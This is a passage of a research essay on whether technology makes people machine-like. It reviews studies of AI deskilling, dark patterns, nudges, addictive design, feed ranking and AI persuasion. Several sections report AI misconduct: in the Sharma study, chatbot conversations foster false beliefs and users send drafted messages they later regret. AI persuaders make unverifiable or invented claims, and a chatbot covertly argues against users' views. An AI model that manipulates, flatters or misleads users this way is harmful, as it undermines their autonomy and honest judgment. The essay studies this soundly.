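Frischmann and Selinger's tests for whether people are being made to behave like simple machines concern regret, beliefs and intentions, according to the index of their book. Regret is a sensible thing to test, because a person who regrets an evening of videos has compared what she did with what she would rather have done, which a simple machine can't do. Similarly, someone who determines her own beliefs can usually say what would change her mind, whereas someone who has only absorbed them may not be able to.

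None of this proves that free will exists, so they propose a wager that people should live, and organise society, as if it exists and matters. They compare this to Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. The reasoning is presumably that a society built on the mistaken belief that free will isn't real could destroy something on which moral responsibility depends, whereas a society that left room for reflection would lose some time and convenience if free will turned out to be an illusion.

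The downside may be larger than that. The philosopher Gregg Caruso, a sceptic about free will, argues that belief in it helps to justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. If he is right, the wager could harm people in prison. One can avoid this by betting only on the capability that Frischmann and Selinger define, and leaving open whether anyone deserves to suffer. But then there is less need for the wager, because even someone who thinks that physics determines every thought can prefer a world in which people stop and reflect.

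### A click and a calculation

*Reversing Turing* describes how Frischmann once carried out something close to step one by accident. Annoyed by notifications, he changed his birthday on Facebook to a random date in midsummer. When that date came, his inbox filled with good wishes. Most of the senders had never known his real birthday, but two were close relatives who did. A script could have sent the same messages in response to the same prompt. Two relatives are too few to generalise from, though, and Frischmann leaves open whether this was a simple mistake or a sign of something worse.

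Clicking "I agree" is a stronger case. Nearly all the software shoppers whom Bakos and colleagues studied didn't open the licence. A browser extension that clicked the button whenever it appeared wouldn't open it either, and the contract would be just as binding. That similarity is a warning sign that people are being made to behave like simple machines.

But the result depends on how broadly one defines the setting. The extension could replace the click but not the decision to install a particular app, which may have involved reading reviews and asking friends. Almost any activity includes some step that a script could perform, such as turning a key in a lock. Frischmann and Selinger would say that agreeing to a contract ought to involve more thought than turning a key. That is plausible, but it is already a value judgment, so the two steps aren't as separate as they look.

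Step two gives a red light only if the clicking habit carries over into the rest of a person's life, which Frischmann and Selinger haven't tested. Anyone who doubts that it does might still object to the terms, but would have no reason to think that pressing the button had changed the person.

A shopkeeper who needs to multiply 347 by 28 types the numbers into a calculator and copies down 9,716. A script could have done that too, so the yellow light comes on again. It turns green at step two, because she knew which calculation to do and why, and she would notice if the answer came out at 97. But for a child who is still learning what multiplication means, the calculator might replace the understanding she is supposed to be acquiring.

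Calculators make sums more machine-like, but the evidence on whether they make pupils worse at mathematics is fairly reassuring. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that pupils who had used calculators in lessons did no worse in tests without them, and did better if they could also use them in the tests.

### Problems with the test

People can be both predictable and free. Anyone who knows a committed vegetarian can predict that she won't order the steak, but this doesn't suggest that someone has programmed her. *Compatibilists* hold that free will is compatible with every event having a cause. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, they think coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges reduce freedom, but mere causation doesn't.

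Frischmann and Selinger can reply that the vegetarian gets a green light at step two. They also define the simple machine as programmed, not only as predictable. But then step one should test for programming, perhaps by changing a person's reasons and seeing whether their behaviour changes. The vegetarian would probably order a steak grown without animals, or at least consider it. The NameDrop experiments changed the reasons drastically, and most of the older participants still accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney. This is better evidence of machine-like behaviour than any number of correct predictions, although the participants would presumably have objected if someone had read them the clause.

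Simple machines may also be the wrong comparison. In the 2020 chapter, Frischmann and Selinger accept that other baselines, such as other species, are possible and leave them for future work. The choice matters because some harmful designs make people less like simple machines. Somebody who scrolls until three in the morning may be impulsive, moody and hard to predict from one minute to the next, and Frischmann and Selinger note that impulsive and emotional states seem particularly human. A test for robotic behaviour could therefore miss the compulsive behaviour that worries many critics of addictive design.

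Ideas about machines change as well. Danaher says that Arnold Schwarzenegger, preparing to play a robot in *The Terminator*, objected to the line "I'll be back" because he thought a machine would say "I will". Today's chatbots use contractions, and they can give Alice sensible advice about being lost. Chatbots don't make Frischmann and Selinger's test obsolete, because it compares people with a simple machine. But the phrase "indistinguishable from a machine" is now less alarming, since a person could fit that description and still be pleasant to talk to.

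The most fundamental difficulty is that step one provides no basis for deciding when to turn the light red. Frischmann and Selinger quote the economist E. F. Schumacher, who described a Buddhist view in which work is a chance to develop one's abilities and to join with others in a common task. By that standard, organising work so that it bores and stupefies people is "little short of criminal". An employer who cares only about output could agree that workers in such a job behave like machines and still see a green light.

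In the chapter on pluralism, they try to supply the missing theory. They distinguish being human, which is biological, from what matters about being human, which they take to be a set of ideals that people inherit, revise and pass on. A slave is always human and always deserves respect, but slavery denies her a share in much of what matters. Because they accept that people can reasonably disagree about the good life, they want to protect the abilities people need to have that disagreement, such as thinking, relating to others and exercising free will.

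This is a sensible starting point, because almost every idea of a good life requires some ability to think. But it doesn't help much with trade-offs. A navigation app weakens one skill and saves an hour a week, and people who value both the skill and the time will disagree about whether to use it.

### Does handing over thinking weaken it?

Researchers can at least test whether people lose an ability when they rely on a machine for it. This bears on whether people only act like machines in one setting or become like them. The usual method is to let people work with an AI system, take it away, and compare their performance with that of people who never had it.

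In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, some pupils could use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some could use a version instructed to give hints but not the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. In an exam without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI.

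Many of the pupils with the ordinary chatbot had just asked it for the answers. The pupils took the exam soon after practising, so the trial shows that they learned less from those lessons, not that they lost anything they already knew. Both versions used the same underlying model, which suggests the harm came from how the ordinary chatbot gave help.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, its users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Engineers who had the assistant write the code tended to score below 40 percent, while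 those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, though, so the more curious engineers may have done better anyway. They also gave the quiz straight after the task, so they couldn't measure the effects over months of work.

Learning less of something new is different from losing an old skill. The best-known evidence of loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from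 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the software caused the fall, experienced people can lose part of a skill quite quickly. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that such software helps doctors detect more adenomas while it is running. A clinic that always uses it might therefore still do better overall, as long as the software keeps working.

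Other experiments have found gains in learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with a specially designed AI tutor. Tests before and after each lesson showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The study covered only two lessons, and the tutor led students through each problem one step at a time. Few people working to a deadline use a chatbot that way.

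Benjamin Lira and colleagues found in *Learning Not Cheating* (2025) that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort, but later wrote better letters on their own, than people who had practised without it. They seem to have learned from seeing good examples. This counts against the idea that a skill always weakens when a machine does the work, although writing a cover letter is a fairly narrow skill with clear models to copy.

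Brain recordings have attracted more attention than any of these trials, but they show less. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People who let a chatbot write for them were evidently less involved in the essay, but working less hard during a task doesn't necessarily weaken the brain. Only 18 people returned for a later session in which the groups swapped tools, too few to show a lasting effect.

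Trials like these measure skills, but Frischmann and Selinger are also concerned about people who let a machine decide what to believe or value. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. For example, a user might ask Claude whether her partner was manipulative, accept its judgment and send the message it drafted.

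Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 such cases daily. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over the study period. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so training a chatbot on user approval could make the problem worse.

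Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or would have believed without the conversation. Some users did come back and describe what had happened. Several had sent messages that Claude wrote and wished they had trusted their own instincts. If regret is the test, these users still had some free will, but they exercised it too late to change the messages.

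## How much do interface features change what people do?

An experiment with a control group can show what people would have done without the chatbot, which a transcript can't. These experiments are easiest to run on features that look the same to every user, such as a button's wording, a default setting, or the number of clicks it takes to refuse.

### Dark patterns

For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan that didn't exist. The participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody charged them. The control group saw plain buttons to accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who chose the second had to click again to say they didn't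 want to protect their data. The aggressive version also made them sit through timed screens about identity theft before they could refuse.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain buttons | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Strahilevitz (2022) gave both sets of figures in slides for California's privacy regulator. The figures differ because some people abandoned the survey partway through, roughly one in eight of those who saw the aggressive version. It seems right to count them as refusals, since they didn't sign up. Even with them counted that way, the aggressive version more than tripled acceptance.

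The aggressive version also made people angry. The mild one more than doubled acceptance without angering them, so a company that wants to keep its customers may do better with mild tricks. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild tricks.

The main weakness is the survey setting, where people may trust the researchers or just want to finish. Nobody had the chance to notice a charge on a bank statement and cancel. Both versions also combined several tricks, but Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tricks separately in another experiment and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked particularly well.

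Field experiments on cookie banners also suggest that design changes what people do. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, while changes to the banner's appearance alone had smaller effects. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues had found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. But their experiment had only 40 participants, and people who agree to install a research extension may not browse like everyone else.

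Someone may also accept cookies because they don't care about them. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues therefore told people to protect their privacy as well as they could while using a video-streaming site's settings. Several common dark patterns still led them to give up information. This is better evidence of manipulation than a high acceptance rate, because these people were trying to keep their information private.

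It is less clear how often people encounter such designs. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an automated crawl of more than 11,000 shopping websites that found almost 2,000 dark patterns. The crawler therefore found none on most of the sites, although it probably missed some patterns.

### The dispute over nudges

Researchers have run far more experiments on nudges than on dark patterns. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 440 results from 212 publications. It expressed each as a *standardised effect*, usually written d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. The average effect was 0.43. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average nudged person did more of the intended behaviour than about 67 percent of people without the nudge.

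Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and reached a very different answer in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022). They corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones, and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person does more of the encouraged behaviour than about 52 percent of people without the nudge, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect.

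Small trials make publication bias worse. Suppose 20 percent of people normally return a form, and a new letter raises this by 1.4 percentage points. In a trial with 200 people in each group, chance alone produces a typical error of 4 points in the measured difference. By the usual standard, a gain is statistically significant only if it is at least 7.8 points (1.96 × 4). If journals publish only significant gains, every published trial of this size will report a gain more than five times the true effect, even if the researchers are honest. With 100,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.35 points, and a trial can detect the true effect without exaggerating it.

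Mertens and colleagues had also noticed the bias. They calculated that correcting for it would lower the average to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe, but they doubted that it was severe. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how many unpublished failures there are, which nobody can observe directly. The phrase "no evidence" also overstates Maier and colleagues' own analysis. They found that effects varied a good deal between studies, so some nudges probably work even if the average is close to zero. An average across reminder letters, cafeteria layouts and pension plans is also a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

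Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, including the failures. These units test nudges, such as rewritten letters, for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people.

| Source of trials | Average rise in the intended behaviour | Rise relative to the control group |
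|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The 1.4-point figure is more believable for a typical nudge, at least the kind government agencies can send by post or email. It may be a poor guide to what a company could achieve by redesigning an entire app.

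### Why defaults do better

Mertens and colleagues found larger effects for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, than for providing information or reminders. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the estimate for structural changes to 0.12 and the estimates for the other groups to almost zero. Even the 0.12 is uncertain, because its plausible range again included zero.

Individual defaults can have large effects. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of those hired under the new rule, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired the year before. The company didn't assign the rule at random, but differences between one year's recruits and the next are unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points.

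A default changes the outcome even for people who are busy, confused or indifferent, because it takes effect without any action from them, whereas a reminder works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, combined 58 studies of defaults and found stronger effects when people took the default as a recommendation, or felt that they already had what it offered and would lose it by opting out. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, though publication bias probably inflated this somewhat, and a few of the defaults had no effect or backfired.

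The extra click on a cookie banner uses the same mechanism. It leaves every option available but makes one easier to choose, and people without a strong preference take the easy one. Recolouring a button doesn't change the effort required, which may be why it affects behaviour less.

A large effect on the first choice can also shrink later. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues followed nine American pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Many employees left their jobs and withdrew the money. Measuring only enrolment would have made the default look far more powerful. The effect of a default subscription could shrink in the same way if people cancel when they see the bill.

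### Using an app more than one wants to

Dark patterns and defaults mostly affect single decisions. Critics of addictive design worry more about things people do dozens of times a day, such as opening an app intending to spend a minute and staying for half an hour. But a long session doesn't show that anything is wrong, since the user may have enjoyed all of it.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) compared what people chose for themselves in advance with what they later did. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. An app on each person's Android phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

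Some participants could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases they couldn't override it on the spot. A person who always did as she planned would have no reason to set a limit, since it could only stop her from doing something she wanted. Yet 78 percent of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the final weeks, without being paid to do so. Over 12 weeks, the group used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16 percent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people have a self-control problem and are aware of it.

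They used a separate treatment to measure habit. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. If the money had been the only reason for cutting back, use should have returned to normal straight away.

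Habit adds to the extra time people spend because of poor self-control, since more use today makes people want more tomorrow. Suppose, to simplify, that poor self-control adds 22 minutes in every period, and that each extra minute in one period leads to half a minute more in the next. The total then builds up to 22 + 11 + 5.5 + …, or 44 minutes. Allcott and colleagues' model is more elaborate and gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of the time people spent on these apps.

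The 22-minute figure is firmer than the 48-minute one, which depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to cost. If habits build up as the model implies, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it declined slightly, perhaps because people lost some motivation. However, 48 minutes may be too low, because the estimate rises when Allcott and colleagues adjust the sample to look more like the American population, and because the model doesn't account for the possibility that one person's use draws in friends.

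People vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cites estimates that a single platform provides benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Cutting back had only a modest effect on well-being. The paid group concentrated better, but the changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

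The experiment's biggest limitation for the question of design is that nobody in it saw a different version of Facebook. The 31 percent covers all the use people would rather have avoided, whatever the reason. Infinite scroll and notifications may account for some of it, but people also struggle with self-control where no such features exist, as with unhealthy food. To measure a feature's effect, researchers have to switch it off. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues did this for autoplay in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use* (2025), and found that people watched significantly less per day and in shorter sessions without it. They studied only 76 people, who were divided on whether autoplay did more harm than good.

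The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's research service, covers the chain from business models that reward engagement to design features, problematic use and harm to well-being. It also discusses which policies work and notes gaps and points of debate. It treats problematic use as a possible result of these designs, and that caution fits the experiments. The Netflix study supports the claim that a feature can increase viewing, and Allcott and colleagues show that much app use is unwanted, but neither study follows a single feature all the way to harm.

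### Is "addiction" the right word?

How much interface features change behaviour has begun to matter in law. An American jury found Meta and Google liable over addictive design in March 2026, and the term "addictive design" now appears for the first time in the operative part of proposed EU legislation (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". In its statement on the EU proposals (ITIF, 2026), it argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also objects that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use is enough to make something addictive, books and television might be addictive too.

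Researchers disagree about whether compulsive social media use is an addiction, according to Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted at length in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Some think it shares enough with addiction, such as loss of control and continuing despite harm, to justify a diagnosis. Others reply that the studies rely on self-reports, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi would keep the word "addiction" for the few people who can't stop even though their use is badly damaging their lives.

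Calling heavy use an addiction may also do harm. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed American adults who used Instagram. About 18 percent thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit. People they prompted to think of their own use as an addiction felt less in control of it.

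Defenders of the word "addiction" can point out that the standard American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling disorder, so an addiction doesn't have to involve a drug. Social media's absence from the manual may only mean that the evidence isn't yet good enough. Allcott and colleagues define addiction economically, as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which they can measure without diagnosing anyone. Their definition also partly answers the objection about books, because few people would pay to limit their own novel reading.

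But this definition covers much milder cases than most people would call "addiction". Someone who wants to spend 20 minutes less on her phone each day meets it, and so does someone who eats too many biscuits. The economists' result and Nesi's view are therefore compatible. Many people use these apps somewhat more than they want to, and a small group can't stop. Nesi thinks platforms will find it easier to escape blame if critics don't distinguish between the two, because attention shifts from fixing the design to diagnosing the user.

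Many criticisms of platforms can be made without the word "addiction". The experts in Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026) use a milder term and still call for stricter regulation. In Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Schull says companies would deny that they set out to addict anyone and say they were optimising engagement. That could well be true, but optimising engagement is still feedback steering, and it would produce unwanted use if companies count unwanted minutes as engagement.

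TikTok rejects the Commission's description of its platform as addictive and points to its screen-time controls. Allcott and colleagues' results offer only limited support for this defence, because the limits they tested were stricter than the ones built into phones and their surveys walked people through setting them. The researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

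### From percentages to control

The experiments support the premise that design changes behaviour, but most of the effects are too small to show that a design controls any particular person. Of the people shown the aggressive dark pattern, 63 percent still didn't sign up, so people in these experiments don't look much like simple machines, which would all have responded the same way.

Small effects can add up across a population: a rise of 1.4 percentage points among 23 million people is about 322,000 people. The average nudge is a poor measure of a platform's power, because performative power depends on the largest change a company could cause, and a company that tests a hundred versions keeps the best one. Picking the best result tends to make the company overestimate its effect, just as selective publication inflates estimates of nudges, but company tests are often large enough to keep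 the error small.

The time limits also offer a partial test of Frischmann and Selinger's claim about manufactured preferences. Researchers can judge the design by a person's own standard, comparing what she does with what she chose for herself the day before. This works only while she still wants something different from what she does. About 42 percent of Allcott and colleagues' participants had no wish to change how much they used their phones. Most of them may simply have been content, but if using an app had led some of them to want exactly what it offered, the test could not distinguish them from the others.

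## How much do ranked feeds and chatbots change what people think and feel?

People may not notice that their wants have shifted to match an app, but researchers can detect the shift by comparing them with similar people who saw something different. Researchers have done this with feeds for more than a decade and, more recently, with chatbots.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts, or some of the negative ones, from the news feeds of several hundred thousand users. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They used software to count emotional words in the users' own posts. People shown fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more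 negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, half of even the sceptics' estimate for the average nudge. Word counts are also a rough guide to feelings, since people may copy their friends' tone without sharing their mood.

The public argument was mostly about consent. Nobody had told the users about the experiment, and the researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although hardly anyone reads such policies. The journal later published an expression of concern. Defenders pointed out that Facebook changed its feed all the time without asking anyone, and that this time it had at least published the results. The reaction gave other platforms a good reason to keep their results private.

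### Turning the ranking off, and on

In a later collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, researchers did ask users for consent. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users of both platforms a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, and they spent less time on the platforms. But their political attitudes and feelings about the other party hardly differed from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

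Critics pointed out that most Americans had firm opinions about the candidates by then, and that three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent on ranked feeds. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

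Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning off a ranked feed reveals its effect only if the effect wears off. A user who has already followed new accounts because the ranking showed them to her will keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. A longer trial wouldn't necessarily have solved this problem.

The researchers tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

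| Share of users who… | Change after turning the ranking on | Change after turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes after turning the ranking off can be distinguished from chance, even though that comparison included about three times as many people. If turning it off had undone the effect, the right-hand column would show drops about as large as the gains on the left. Some of the gains only just pass the usual test of significance, but an index of all the policy and news questions also moved, by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either direction.

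The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent against 14.6 percent) and fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 percent against 26.7 percent). People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never left. X's feed therefore changed its own future data, as the systems in Krueger and colleagues' tests did. Gauthier and colleagues don't show that the software had learned to cause this change or that anyone at X wanted it to.

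People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who never touched the setting. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but couldn't adjust for personality. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. X has changed its ranking since the study, so today's feed may not shift views to the right.

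### Moving only the hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment run without the platform's help. In it, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feed on X before they saw it. Hancock, who worked on the Facebook study, was one of the researchers, but this time the participants had agreed to take part.

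A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, distrust of other people and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group had these posts moved far down the page for a week, while another group had extra ones moved up. Each had its own control group. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, as saying that they "didn't remove anything", partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

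Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The team compares shifts of this size to about three years of the long-run rise in American party hostility. That comparison overstates the strength of the evidence, because the plausible range for each figure runs from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees, and the final survey came only a day after the trial ended. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but those effects had gone by the final survey.

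About 74 percent of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience of X. The reordering had no detectable effect on how long they spent there or how often they reposted. This suggests that X could push hostile posts down without losing much business, although a larger study might find a small loss.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter users' reactions to posts from their own ranked feeds with their reactions to posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking, which rewarded engagement, favoured angry posts and attacks on the other side, and users said these made them feel worse about their political opponents. They didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained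 less anger but leaned more towards opinions the users already held. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it doesn't show that anyone's views changed.

The results conflict less than they appear to. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the 2020 experiment, for example, Facebook users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they expected to matter and cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent. The experiments also measured different opinions. People probably change their minds more easily about a recent criminal investigation than about which party they support, and X's ranked feed shifted only the more changeable kind of opinion. Differences in platform and year could also explain some of the conflict. No experiment has turned on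 a ranked feed for people who had never used one.

### Chatbots against debating champions

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer an objection as soon as a user makes it, which seems to make it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than a fixed message written by the same model.

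*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

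| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14, depending on the study |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to a debater's speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner made things up.

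In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. So the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, though giving away a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation decision. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that it had only overwhelmed people momentarily.

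The contest also suited the AI in some ways. Canvassers normally speak to people face to face, but here the human persuaders had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They were also talking to strangers, who may trust them less than they would trust a friend or a doctor. The people they tried to persuade had signed up for a study and were paid to keep talking, typically for 14 minutes.

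In experiments during real election campaigns, chatbots moved American voters about two to four points towards the presidential candidate they opposed, but moved Canadians and Poles about ten, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The chatbots seldom changed how the Americans planned to vote. According to Science Media Centre Spain, nobody measured how the participants actually voted.

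### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Almost all of this evidence comes from conversations that researchers arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

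Eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to listen to an argument.

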